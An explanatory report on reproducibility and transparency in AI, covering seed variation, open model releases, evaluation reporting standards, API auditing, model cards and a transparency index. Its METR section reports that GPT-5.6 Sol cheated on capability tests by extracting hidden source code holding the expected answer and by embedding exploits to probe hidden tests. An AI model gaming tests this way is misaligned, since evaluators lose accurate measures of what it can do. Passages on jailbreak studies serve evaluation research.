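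Few medical AI studies share their code. *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging* found that 65 of 371 studies (17.5%) did, including those that offered it only on request. The rate was 15.8% for studies from 2017 to 2023, and the totals imply about 19% for later ones. *Machine and Deep Learning for the Diagnosis, Prognosis, and Treatment*, a review of cervical cancer research, found that 6 of 153 studies shared code and 20 made their data freely available. *Predictive modelling of brain disorders with magnetic resonance imaging* also found that most studies provided no code, although several prominent journals require transparent methods.

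A checklist can at least expose what is missing. *Temporomandibular Joint Osteoarthritis Diagnosis Employing Artificial Intelligence* applied a checklist to seven studies of a disease of the jaw joint. All seven explained the clinical problem, but only three described how they had transformed the data before training, and only one showed that its patients were representative of a real clinic. That last item matters most for predicting how the model will behave elsewhere.

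### Same recipe, different model

Even if a developer publishes the data, the code and every setting, training still involves chance. A random seed, the number that starts the program's random number generator, determines the initial weights and the order of the training data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) investigated how much this chance matters.

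Developers normally judge a model by testing it on held-out examples, which come from the same source as the training data but were not used in training. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on that test but behave differently elsewhere. Because the test doesn't distinguish between these models, the developer gets an arbitrary one. This differs from the familiar problem of misleading training data. If a skin-cancer model learns to look for the ink marks that doctors draw around suspicious spots, every model trained on those images should learn to do the same. When the procedure is underspecified, one model may learn such a shortcut while another trained the same way does not.

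To look for this, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier, ResNet-50, changing only the seed. The copies performed almost identically on the held-out test, with an average accuracy of 75.9% and a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On pixelated versions of the images, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. A copy's score on the ordinary test barely predicted its score on the pixelated images, so choosing the copy with the highest test score would not have found the most robust one.

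Pretraining on far more data did not remove the effect. Thirty copies of a stronger classifier that differed only in the final stage of training averaged 86.2% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.09 points. On images with altered contrast, the standard deviation was 1.9 points.

Medical models showed the same pattern. The researchers made ten versions of a system that detects eye disease in photographs of the retina, varying only the random starting point of the last training stage. The versions differed more on photographs from a type of camera not used in the training data than on the standard test. Only 287 photographs came from the new camera, but a statistical test indicated that the small sample was unlikely to explain the difference (*p* = 0.007). Ten versions of a skin-disease classifier also varied in their accuracy for different skin types, though the evidence for this was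 weaker. A hospital that retrained such a model from a perfect description could match the published accuracy and still get a model that performs worse on images from the hospital's own cameras.

### Which requests a chatbot refuses

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict text, then post-train it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Jailbreaks are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) asked how far the data determine which requests a model refuses.

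The researchers used 25 sets of pretraining data, which they call data recipes. For each recipe, they took three pretrained models that differed only in their seed and gave each one the same safety training in two separate runs, with the examples in a different order. This produced 150 models with a billion weights each. Every model answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times, and the researchers recorded how often it didn't refuse each prompt. They then calculated how closely these rates matched between pairs of models.

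Chance in the 20 answers would keep even two identical models from matching perfectly. To correct for this, the researchers divided the raw correlation *r* between models *a* and *b* by a measure of how reliable each model's own rates were:

corrected correlation = *r* / √(ρₐ × ρ_b),

where ρ is the correlation between the rates from a model's odd-numbered and even-numbered answers, adjusted for the full 20.

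| What the two models share | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| The same data, in different runs | 0.811 |
| Neither the data nor the run | 0.779 |

Models from separate runs on the same data agreed only slightly more than models trained on different data. Publishing the seed barely increases this agreement. The researchers retrained one model twice from its original seed, with identical starting weights and the data in the same order. Agreement between pairs of these three models averaged 0.844, compared with 0.814 for models trained on that data from different seeds. Parallel processors do not always add numbers in the same order, which changes the rounding, and these tiny differences can grow over a long training run.

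The recipe was more informative about how often a model gave in overall, accounting for about 49% of the variation in that rate, though the 95% interval ran from 12% to 70%. Even so, when the researchers compared two recipes using one model from each, they got the order wrong 23.4% of the time.

Other experiments show that safety behavior can be sensitive to small parts of the training process. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) started from one partly trained model and made branches that differed only in the last portion of their pretraining data. The branches refused similarly after the first stage of safety training, but an identical second stage weakened their refusals by different amounts. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) gave models further training on the same data with five different seeds. Harmfulness rose substantially every time but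 by varying amounts, so an outsider could have predicted the direction of the change but not its exact size.

There is also evidence that training runs can differ less. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) studied an effect in which training on narrowly bad material, such as risky financial advice, makes a model behave badly in general. Changing the training schedule made little difference, and the remaining gaps shrank as the researchers asked more questions. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared how models from different seeds predict the next piece of text. Larger models grew more alike again late in training, but the smaller ones never did. Chang and colleagues' models are tiny by current standards, so runs of a leading model may differ less than theirs did.

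Few groups have the computing budget to repeat a training run and compare the results. Chang and colleagues cite a project that pretrained ten models with seven billion weights each, using about 15,000 processor-hours per model. *SHARD* (2026), which proposes a method of safety training, did not retrain with several seeds because its computing budget was too small. For two of the seven models, the researchers instead collected five answers to each prompt from the finished model. This measures how much one model's answers vary, but it can't show how a second training run would turn out.

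### Olmo 3, with everything released

Most "open" language models come with their weights but not their training data or code. A fully open model includes all three. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the most complete examples, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American research institute. The release contains the training data for every stage, including about six trillion tokens (short pieces of text) for pretraining. It also includes the code, training logs, tests, and checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training).

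Several newer families follow the same approach. Ai2 (2026) released Olmo Hybrid in March. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) documents a model trained on AMD's processors, with checkpoints from each major stage. In October, *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) presented a Swiss family with up to 70 billion weights that also handles images and sound.

A release like this lets outsiders investigate the model's training as well as test the snapshot. They can search the training data for a test's questions to see whether the model could have memorized the answers. If the model shows a dangerous habit, they can test earlier checkpoints to find when it appeared and look at what the model was learning at the time. They can also resume training from a checkpoint with different data and see whether the habit still develops. *Similar Models Learn Differently* did this kind of experiment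 with an earlier Olmo model, and Chang and colleagues also used openly released training runs in their study.

Retraining is possible but expensive. Training the original 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 Think took about 56 days on 1,024 processors. At $2 per processor-hour, that is

56 × 24 × 1,024 × $2 ≈ $2.75 million.

About 47 of those days went to pretraining and nine to post-training, during which the team tried several settings and kept the best. An improved version, Olmo 3.1 Think, took another 21 days on 224 processors, or roughly $226,000 at the same price. One rerun would show that the recipe works, but measuring how much the results vary would take several, and three would cost more than $8 million.

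Even a faithful rerun of the training is likely to end with different weights, so a rerun could not confirm the origin of the released weights through an exact match. An outsider could instead continue training briefly from one checkpoint and compare the progress with the published logs. This would take much less computing and would test at least part of Ai2's account of how it made the model.

The weights are the most useful part of the release for predicting behavior. Someone who wants to know how often Olmo 3 gives dangerous help should test Olmo 3 itself, since a retrained copy may refuse different requests. Even a clean test can miss rare failures and may not resemble real use.

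### How much to release

The argument for full release is that it allows scrutiny by people the developer did not choose. Ai2 argued in July 2026 that fully open models are essential to such scrutiny. Haibe-Kains and colleagues add that preparing methods for publication can reveal biases to the authors themselves. They also say that inaccessible code and data have contributed to unwarranted and possibly harmful clinical trials.

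The most serious objection is misuse. Anyone who has the weights can train the model further, and *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* shows how readily that weakens safeguards. A developer can't recall a file that thousands of people have copied. The Apertus team makes users accept a use policy before downloading, which creates a record of who agreed but doesn't prevent misuse. Companies also have a commercial reason for secrecy, since a full recipe would let competitors skip years of costly experiments. As Xu and colleagues note, the most capable models are available only through their developers' interfaces, and fully open models are still less capable than models released with only their weights. The models that outsiders can study most thoroughly are therefore not the ones with the most dangerous capabilities.

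The risk of misuse is mainly a reason to withhold weights, and privacy is a reason to withhold patients' images and perhaps the weights trained on them. Neither is a strong reason to withhold the settings or the results for each test case. Where secrecy is justified, a few independent investigators could still do some verification if they were given access, as the critics proposed. They could have recomputed the 2020 results on the American mammograms without Google publishing any images.

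## Repeating the test: how evaluations are reported

METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, measured how long a software task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete. It got about 11 hours under one scoring rule and more than 270 hours under another. Sol is a closed model. OpenAI keeps the weights, code and training data private, so outsiders can't retrain it as they could Olmo 3. At most they can repeat a measurement like METR's, and to do that they need to know exactly how METR got its number.

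*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), by METR's researchers, proposes a measure called the 50% time horizon. The researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks and have AI models attempt the same tasks. A model's time horizon is how long skilled people take to do the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. It is not how long the model itself can keep running, as eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) cautions.

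Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. Cheating here means exploiting a bug in the test or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. It also packed exploits into its intermediate submissions to find out what a hidden set of tests contained. METR computed the time horizon in three ways:

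| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | None reported |

None of these rules isolates what Sol can do. Counting every cheat as a failure may underestimate it, because it might have solved some of the same tasks honestly if it had been unable to cheat. Counting cheats as successes credits it with work it didn't do. Excluding cheated attempts would be harmless if Sol cheated at random, but doing so left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. According to The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, so a few attempts can change the estimate a lot.

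The choice of rule also changes how Sol ranks. At 11.3 hours, it is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. That figure also puts it behind Claude Mythos Preview, which reached at least 16 hours. At 270 hours, Sol would be far ahead of both. METR considered none of the figures robust. It judged that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models, based partly on other test scores from OpenAI.

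METR believes that the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often a model cheats, so someone who repeated the test with different instructions might get a different answer even under the same rule. "Eleven hours" describes Sol only together with the snapshot, the tasks, the instructions, the agent software, the definition of cheating and the interval of 5 to 40 hours. The problem is not limited to Sol. By November, METR's staff had warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) that capabilities are "getting harder to measure".

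### The STREAM checklist

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed list of what a reader needs from an evaluation report. It has 28 criteria, in six groups, for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. The researchers drew up the list after consulting 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society.

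| Group | What the developer must report |
|---|---|
| Threat relevance (3) | The capability and threat in question; which results would show that the capability is present or absent; a sample question and answer |
| Construction and grading (9) | Number of questions; answer format and scoring; who wrote and checked the answer key. For human graders: who they were, how they graded, how far they agreed. For an automated grader: which model it was, how it graded, whether anyone checked it against other graders |
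| Elicitation (3) | Exact model version; active safeguards and attempts to get around them; methods for drawing out the model's full ability |
| Performance (3) | Summary scores; uncertainty and number of runs; results under other test conditions |
| Baseline (5) | For a human comparison: who took part, how they scored, how the testers got their best performance. Without one: why not, and what to compare with instead |
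| Interpretation (5) | Overall conclusion and its evidence; what would prove it wrong; predictions for the near future; time allowed for interpreting results before release; notable disagreements |

Each criterion has a minimum, worth half a point, and a stricter version worth a full point. For example, a developer meets the minimum on elicitation by stating how it prompted the model, which tools the model had, and whether it took the best of several answers. Full credit requires much more detail, including the temperature (a setting that controls how random the output is) and limits on time or text length. The information has to be in the report itself, not in a linked paper.

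Several of these items can change a score greatly. Suppose a model solves a problem in 20% of its attempts. If the evaluator allows five independent attempts and counts the best, the model succeeds with probability 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Both figures are correct, but readers can't compare either one with other results unless they know how many attempts were allowed. The choice of grader matters too. McCaslin and colleagues cite evidence that automated graders can recognize answers from their own model family and score them more leniently.

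The criterion on uncertainty calls for error bars, the confidence level and the number of runs. For a test of *n* questions on which the model gets a share *p* right, the usual approximation to the 95% interval is

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

On a test of 33 questions, a score of 50% has a margin of error of about 17 percentage points, so a model that scored 60% might not be any better. Running the same 33 questions ten times would average out the model's randomness but not enlarge the sample of questions. Halving the margin would take 132 questions. Readers therefore learn little from an error bar unless the report states whether it reflects repeated runs, the choice of questions or both.

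Some of this information could help an attacker, such as a sample question about modifying a pathogen or a description of how testers got past the safeguards. McCaslin and colleagues let the developer redact such details without losing points if it gives them to an independent party, such as a government AI security institute, and prints that party's statement in the report. The institute can then verify the developer's claim. The public has to trust the institute, but that is still better than having only the developer's word. The developer can also show how hard the test is without revealing a redacted passage, for instance by noting that it is a four-step protocol of about 600 words.

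### How three reports scored

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the STREAM checklist to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports came out in spring 2025, before the checklist existed, and were among the most detailed of their time. For most tests, two analysts scored each criterion separately, then the group settled disagreements and invited comments from the companies. All three researchers had helped write STREAM, so this was not an independent trial of the standard.

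No test in the Gemini report met more than 5 of 19 applicable criteria, even partially. The best test in the Claude Opus 4 report met 11 of 23. In the o3 report, one test met 11 of 20 and another met 8 of 22. Combining the best practices from all three reports would have met 16 of 23 criteria at least partially, which suggests that the companies could improve a good deal by copying one another. But none of the reports included a sample question, fully described elicitation or stated what result would have changed its conclusion.

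A correct and repeatable score can still mislead. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a test of troubleshooting in virology, which suggested that o3 was no more capable. OpenAI had used an early version of the test, in which the model picks a single correct answer. The test's designers later recommended a harder format, in which the model has to identify every correct answer. In that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. An outsider who repeated OpenAI's test exactly would have confirmed the 59% and missed the improvement.

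McCaslin and colleagues say their standard rates the reporting of a test rather than its quality, so a developer could earn full marks for a thorough account of a bad test. They hope experts who read the account will notice the problems.

### A shorter card

STREAM is too detailed for someone choosing between models. Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025), in *EvalCards*, reviewed 68 papers on the reporting of evaluations and proposed a card of about a page. It has these fields:

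- the kinds of input and output tested, such as text or images
- the languages tested, which may be fewer than the model supports
- capability results, each with its benchmark, metric and score, and whether the prompt included worked examples
- safety results in the same format
- risk assessments by third parties, with the evaluator's name and a link
- footnotes from the developer, for example a link to the test code

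The researchers also want the cards to be easy to write, read and find, and they suggest a standard file name in the model's repository. Unlike STREAM, they propose a procedure for challenging a card, in which developers name a team to answer challenges, publish deadlines for its replies and correct errors that it confirms.

Dhar and colleagues filled in cards from existing documentation. The card for OLMo 2, a predecessor of Olmo 3, lists nine capability results and one safety score, 80.6, with no metric, so a reader can't tell whether it is a percentage of refusals, harmless answers or something else. The card for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, lists 63 languages and 11 capability results, six of them without a metric. It has no safety results, and neither card has a third-party assessment. Printing "N.A" in an empty field makes the gap obvious, but the card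 format has no dedicated field for error bars, the number of attempts, the grader or the active safeguards, so even a complete card may not contain enough to repeat a test.

### The same name, another model

Even a complete report goes out of date when the product changes. In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, complained for weeks about declining quality. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that Anthropic traced the problem to three changes in the product, while the model's weights and the API stayed the same. One change, on 4 March, lowered the default effort setting, which governs how much the model reasons before it answers, from high to medium. Another, on 16 April, added a standing instruction to be less wordy, which Anthropic said made the code worse in combination with other changes. Anthropic withdrew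 the instruction four days later.

Anthropic's evaluations did not at first reproduce the problem. An outsider who reran a published test through the API would presumably have missed it too, because the change was in the setup around the model snapshot, not in the snapshot itself.

Faults in the computers that run a model can have similar effects. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) notes that in 2025 such faults degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone detected them, and at their peak affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

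Outsiders can cheaply monitor models for changes. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" every hour to 189 endpoints, the addresses at which providers serve models. They asked for one token in reply, along with the probabilities of the most likely tokens. Those probabilities vary slightly even when nothing has changed, so the researchers flagged a change only when the averages shifted far outside the endpoint's normal range. Over more than four months they found 37 suspected changes. Thirty-four of them affected models with public weights, where a user might expect the most stability, and none affected OpenAI's 19 endpoints. When asked about earlier suspected changes, two providers said they couldn't share details and two others did not reply.

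Only 23% of the endpoints on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, returned probabilities. The method in the 2026 paper does not need them. It searches for prompts on which the model's two most likely first tokens are almost tied, because a tiny change in the weights can reverse their order. The researchers tested the method on 131 endpoints, using only the returned text.

Both methods compare an endpoint with its own past. They can show that something changed, but not what changed or whether it affects safety. They also can't establish that the endpoint served the right snapshot to begin with.

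### Testing which model is answering

An outsider needs a reference copy to check a model's identity. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, tests whether a provider secretly answers some requests with a cheaper model. It works for models with public weights. Detecting substitution is difficult because honest providers also differ from one another in the temperatures, standing instructions and repetition penalties they choose.

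The auditor sends 200 prompts and runs the claimed model on its own computer to work out how surprising each answer would be if that model had written it. For each token *t* in an answer, let *s*ₜ be its surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. Let *H*ₜ be the surprisal the model would expect on average at that point, and σₜ² the variance. The answer's score is

*z* = Σ(*s*ₜ − *H*ₜ) / √(Σσₜ²).

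An answer that the claimed model wrote should have a *z* near zero. The auditor then looks for the temperature that brings the sum of all 200 scores closest to zero. This cancels most of the differences between honest providers, because those differences tend to shift all the scores together. If the provider has substituted another model, a few answers remain surprising at any temperature. The auditor counts the answers with *z* above 3 and compares the count with a threshold.

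The researchers set the threshold by simulating audits of the genuine model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. They found the 95th percentile of the count for each configuration and took the largest. They measured false alarms on 26 real endpoints that appeared honest, and detection on mixtures of answers from the genuine model and a known substitute.

| Claimed model and type of request | Highest false-alarm rate | Detection when 10% of answers are substitutes |
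|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, short answers | 3.5% | 33% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, ordinary use | 0.2% | 69% |
| Gemma-4-31B, short answers | 0.3% | 89% |
| Gemma-4-31B, ordinary use | 6.9% | 100% |

The detection rates are for one main substitute per model. Across all 16 combinations of substitute and setting, the median detection rate was 99%. The test's one serious weakness was the previous Qwen release as served by Qwen's own developer. In ordinary use, the test never detected this substitute at a 10% share, even with 400 requests, and detected it only 7% of the time at a 25% share.

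An audit costs less than 16 cents in fees, so a watchdog could test thousands of endpoints. But it should not treat one alarm as proof. Suppose providers cheat on 50 of 1,000 endpoints, and every honest endpoint has the worst false-alarm rate, 6.9%. The honest endpoints would set off about 66 alarms and the dishonest ones at most 50. Retesting flagged endpoints with fresh prompts would help separate the two groups. A determined cheater may also try to recognize the auditor's prompts and answer those honestly, so *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) recommends prompts that look like ordinary traffic.

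None of this works on GPT-5.6 Sol, because outsiders have no copy of its weights to compare with. An evaluator with early access could record how the tested snapshot responds to a set of prompts for which its top responses are almost equally likely, then check later whether the public product responds the same way. That would connect a published score to the model in service. The check might also flag harmless hardware changes, and the evaluator would have to keep the prompts secret.

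### From a repeated score to a forecast

When an outsider repeats a test and gets the reported score within its error bars, readers no longer have to take the developer's word for that score. This is an advantage over a patent, which may contain no measurements, and over a training recipe, which produces a different model. But the scores that matter most for safety are often the hardest for the public to repeat. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities prefer versions without safeguards, and METR had access to a "railfree" version of Sol that ordinary customers can't use. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that even a very detailed report may not allow replication when the model version, the agent software or the test is private.

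Evaluators also have a good reason to keep test questions private when the subject matter isn't dangerous. Once questions are public, they can end up in the training data of later models, which may then score well from memory. Evaluators can avoid this by keeping most questions secret and sharing them only with a few trusted testers, but then fewer people can repeat the test and check the score.

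Even a repeatable score predicts performance in use only if the test conditions resemble use. Suppose a second evaluator reran METR's tasks and got 11.3 hours again. A company that wanted Sol to do an 11-hour programming job still couldn't count on success half the time. Its job might have no hidden tests to exploit, or might have loopholes that nobody had noticed, and its engineers would word their instructions differently. Tests built on real conversations bring the inputs closer to use. In an ordinary report, the most useful item for such a company is probably the results under other conditions, which STREAM includes as a criterion. If the score changes little when the prompts, tools and safeguards change, the company has some reason to expect a similar result in its own setting. Sol's estimate, by contrast, rose from 11 hours to more than 270 when only the scoring rule changed.

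## Model cards: the 2019 proposal and what developers fill in

A thorough evaluation report can still leave out what a model is for and which people it is likely to fail. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed covering both in a "model card", a document of one or two pages that developers would release with every trained model. The card would contain test results and describe the uses the developers intended. The researchers, most of them at Google, presented the idea at a conference in January 2019.

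"Model Cards for Model Reporting" responded to failures that came to light only after companies had put their models into use. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, found that commercial face recognition systems could not detect her face. Later research showed that such systems made disproportionately many errors on darker-skinned women. A single accuracy figure can hide this disparity. If a system fails on 30% of faces in a group that makes up 5% of the test photos, and on 3% of all other faces, its overall error rate is only 4.35%.

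Mitchell and colleagues therefore wanted separate results for each group and for combinations of groups, such as older women. Their card has nine sections:

- model details: who made it, when, which version, what type of model, and whom to contact
- intended use, including uses the model is not suitable for
- factors that may change performance, such as groups of people, types of camera or lighting
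- metrics: how the developer measured errors and uncertainty
- evaluation data
- training data
- quantitative analyses: the results for each factor and combination
- ethical considerations
- caveats and recommendations

"Model Cards for Model Reporting" does not ask companies to reveal proprietary training techniques. Where the training data are confidential, it asks only for basic information about the groups the data cover. It is stricter about evaluation data, which should include data sets that anyone can obtain. Readers could then check how the model performed without knowing how to rebuild it.

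### The smile detector

Mitchell and colleagues filled in an example card for a neural network that detects whether a person in a photograph is smiling. They intended the network for uses such as adding cartoon smiles to pictures, describing photos to blind people or finding cheerful shots in an album. They ruled out using it to detect emotions, because the people who labeled the photos had judged only how the faces looked.

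The researchers trained and tested the network on separate parts of CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photos. The card gives four error rates:

- false positive rate: the share of unsmiling faces that the model labels as smiling
- false negative rate: the share of smiling faces that it labels as not smiling
- false discovery rate: the share of its "smiling" labels that are wrong
- false omission rate: the share of its "not smiling" labels that are wrong

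All four error rates are between 4% and 14%, but they differ by age and gender. The false discovery rate is much higher for older men than for other groups, so a "smiling" label on an older man's photo is more likely to be wrong. Men as a whole have a higher false negative rate than women, so the model misses a larger share of their smiles.

The developer of a photo album app can use this card to predict how the model will behave. Suppose the false positive and false negative rates are both 10%, and 500 of the 1,000 photos in an album show a smile. The model will pick about 450 photos with smiles and 50 without, so a tenth of its picks will be wrong. The developer can also expect older men to make up a larger share of the wrong picks than of the album.

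Now suppose a passport office runs the same model on 1,000 photos, of which only 50 show a smile. The model will find 45 of them and wrongly pick 95 unsmiling faces, so about 68% of its picks will be wrong. The false discovery rate has risen because smiles are rarer:

false discovery rate = FPR × (1 − π) / [FPR × (1 − π) + (1 − FNR) × π],

where FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates and π is the share of faces that are smiling. The two underlying rates might change as well, since passport photos do not look much like pictures of celebrities. The card has no results by race, skin type, camera or lighting, and the researchers list these as gaps.

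A short card can be this informative because the model has one task. Every photo has a right answer, the model can be wrong in only two ways, and a reader can judge how closely their own photos resemble the test set. A chatbot's users may ask for a poem, a diagnosis or a way to break into a computer, and nobody can list in advance every request or every way an answer could do harm.

A second example covers a classifier from Jigsaw, a unit of Google, that scores online comments for toxicity. Mitchell and colleagues tested its first and fifth versions on artificial sentences that differed in their identity terms. Version 1 performed poorly on terms such as "lesbian" and "gay", while version 5 treated the terms more equally. The first version's results would have misled a reader about the fifth, so the researchers wanted developers to update the card with every release.

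"Model Cards for Model Reporting" acknowledges that a card's accuracy depends on its writers' honesty. The paper says a standard format is unlikely to prevent misleading cards in the near future, and recommends using cards alongside outside audits and adversarial testing.

### Cards on Hugging Face

Mitchell later joined Hugging Face, the largest public repository of models, which adopted the model card as a standard file. Hugging Face makes the sections on bias, risks and limitations optional, according to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026).

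Early studies of the repository found uneven documentation. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analyzed about 32,000 cards and found that having a card moderately affected how often people downloaded a model. From this and other studies, Chae and colleagues conclude that developers usually described the model, its training data and its intended use, but often neglected its limitations and how they had evaluated it. One 2023 study found a significant gap between the performance providers claimed and the performance users got.

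Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded models as of 11 January 2026. Of these, 498 had a card, and 376 had fields specifically about safety. Only 106 had an acceptable use policy, which lists prohibited uses. The researchers also searched the cards for keywords on a dozen safety topics and found terms for information security in 288 cards, for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons in 256, and for harmful bias in 183.

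These counts probably overstate how many cards address each topic. The keywords for weapons include any word that begins with "capabilit", so a card that describes a model's coding capabilities counts as mentioning weapons. Similarly, instructions for setting up a software environment count as a mention of environmental impact.

The amount of safety vocabulary in a card depended mostly on the model's developer. Cards from Meta and Google contained many of the keywords, while those for Alibaba's Qwen models contained few. A model's popularity explained less than 1% of the variation, which suggests that user demand does little to improve documentation.

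Many of the safety sections contain only a general warning, for example that the model may generate harmful content. That warning applies to nearly every language model, so it doesn't help a reader choose a model or predict what it will do. A useful section would list the attacks the developer tried and how often they worked.

### A safety card for open weights

Chae and colleagues propose a separate "safety card" for models with public weights. It begins with the model's lineage, which covers the exact checkpoint it started from, any models merged into it, and any models whose outputs helped train it. The last group matters because a developer may use a rival's chatbot to write training examples or grade answers, and the new model can pick up some of the chatbot's behavior without sharing its weights.

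Knowing a model's lineage can help predict its weaknesses. In Chang and colleagues' jailbreak experiment, models that shared a pretraining run had nearly the same weaknesses, while models trained separately on the same data agreed much less. A tester who knows the exact base checkpoint can therefore choose which known weaknesses to try first, whereas a description of the data would help much less. However, all the models in that experiment had the same safety training, so models that share a base but differ in safety training may be less alike.

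In the next part of the safety card, the developer reports which safety tuning methods it used, whether humans or AI models supplied the feedback, and how much of the AI feedback humans checked. The developer then describes how the model responds to direct harmful requests, paraphrased ones, role-play, gradual escalation over several messages, and jailbreaks, and gives the size of the test set, who or what graded the answers, and the date. The final parts cover known failures, areas the developer has not tested, and advice for people who modify the model.

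A sample entry is "Refuses 95% of direct requests", which is the kind of information a reader needs to predict behavior. But many other entries are checkboxes, including one for whether the model resists role-play jailbreaks. A checked box could mean that the model resists 60% of them or 99.9%. Chae and colleagues also make benchmark results optional, on the principle of "provenance over benchmarks". For predicting behavior, benchmarks seem more useful than provenance, because they measure how often failures occur, while provenance only suggests where to look for them.

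Even a detailed safety card describes only one version of a model. Suppose a company takes the model that refused 95% of harmful requests, trains it further on help-desk conversations, and uploads the result with the original card. If the new model refuses only 80%, the card is wrong about it, even though the original developer was honest and the company didn't mean to weaken the safeguards. Nobody can calculate the new rate from the old one, because the damage from further training varies even with the random seed.

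The template therefore instructs anyone who modifies a model to repeat the safety tests and update or replace the card. For future work, Chae and colleagues suggest signing cards cryptographically and developing software that carries lineage information from one version to the next. If a signature also covered a fingerprint of the weights, users could at least tell when a card belonged to a different file.

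One objection to model cards is that mandatory disclosures, such as nutrition labels and privacy notices, often fail to help the people they are meant for. Chae and colleagues reasonably reply that model cards are for developers, who are better able to use technical information. But their template has nine parts and dozens of fields, which is a lot to ask of a hobbyist who uploads a modified model. Another objection is that developers will report selectively. The researchers answer that this becomes harder if the card, the use policy and the license must be consistent, but three documents from the same developer can be consistent and still be wrong. Third-party audits, which they also suggest, would do more to verify the claims.

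### What the largest companies disclose

In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose about their leading foundation models, which are general-purpose models. The index has 100 indicators, each worth one point. Thirty-four concern the resources that went into the model, such as data and computing power, and 30 concern the model itself, including its capabilities, risks and release. The other 36 cover what happens afterwards, such as how people use the model and how the company monitors it. Two members of the team scored each indicator independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then respond, which raised their scores by almost 10 points on average.

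The average final score was 40.69, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, followed by Writer with 72 and AI21 Labs with 66. Anthropic scored 46, Google 41, Amazon 39, OpenAI 35, DeepSeek 32, Meta 31, Alibaba 26 and Mistral 18. Midjourney and xAI came last with 14 each.

The drop since 2024 partly reflects changes to the index. Fifty-five of the indicators were new, the team made others stricter, and it scored several companies for the first time. However, scores also fell for seven of the nine companies included in both years. Mistral's score fell by 37 points, Meta's by 29 and OpenAI's by 14. Some companies disclosed less than before. AI21 Labs no longer gave the size of its training data, OpenAI no longer named its computing provider, and Meta published no technical report for Llama 4.

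The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to the summary page of Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Companies that write their own reports can include facts they have never published. For six companies, including Mistral and Anthropic, the team had to rely on public information, so part of Mistral's fall may be due to the change in method.

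Disclosure varied greatly by subject:

| Subject | Average share of indicators met |
|---|---|
| Properties of the training data, such as size and languages | 15% |
| Usage data | 25% |
| Computing power and its environmental effects | 26% |
| Impact: who uses the model and in which products | 29% |
| How the company acquired its data | 31% |
| Risks | 32% |
| Safeguards trained into the model | 37% |
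| Capabilities | 40% |
| Monitoring after release | 43% |
| Acceptable use policy | 69% |

Twelve of the 13 companies published capability tests, but only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI tested for risks before release and published the results at release. Only IBM published the code and prompts needed to repeat its risk tests. Three companies reported how well their safeguards worked. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions, so readers could not tell how much of a high score came from memorization.

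Wan and colleagues explain much of this by incentives. High capability scores help sell a model, and publishing its risks may invite lawsuits. Copyright cases discourage companies from describing their training data. Google told the team that figures on computing power could help competitors work out its methods. But IBM met all 34 indicators on resources, which Wan and colleagues take as a sign that companies' choices also matter.

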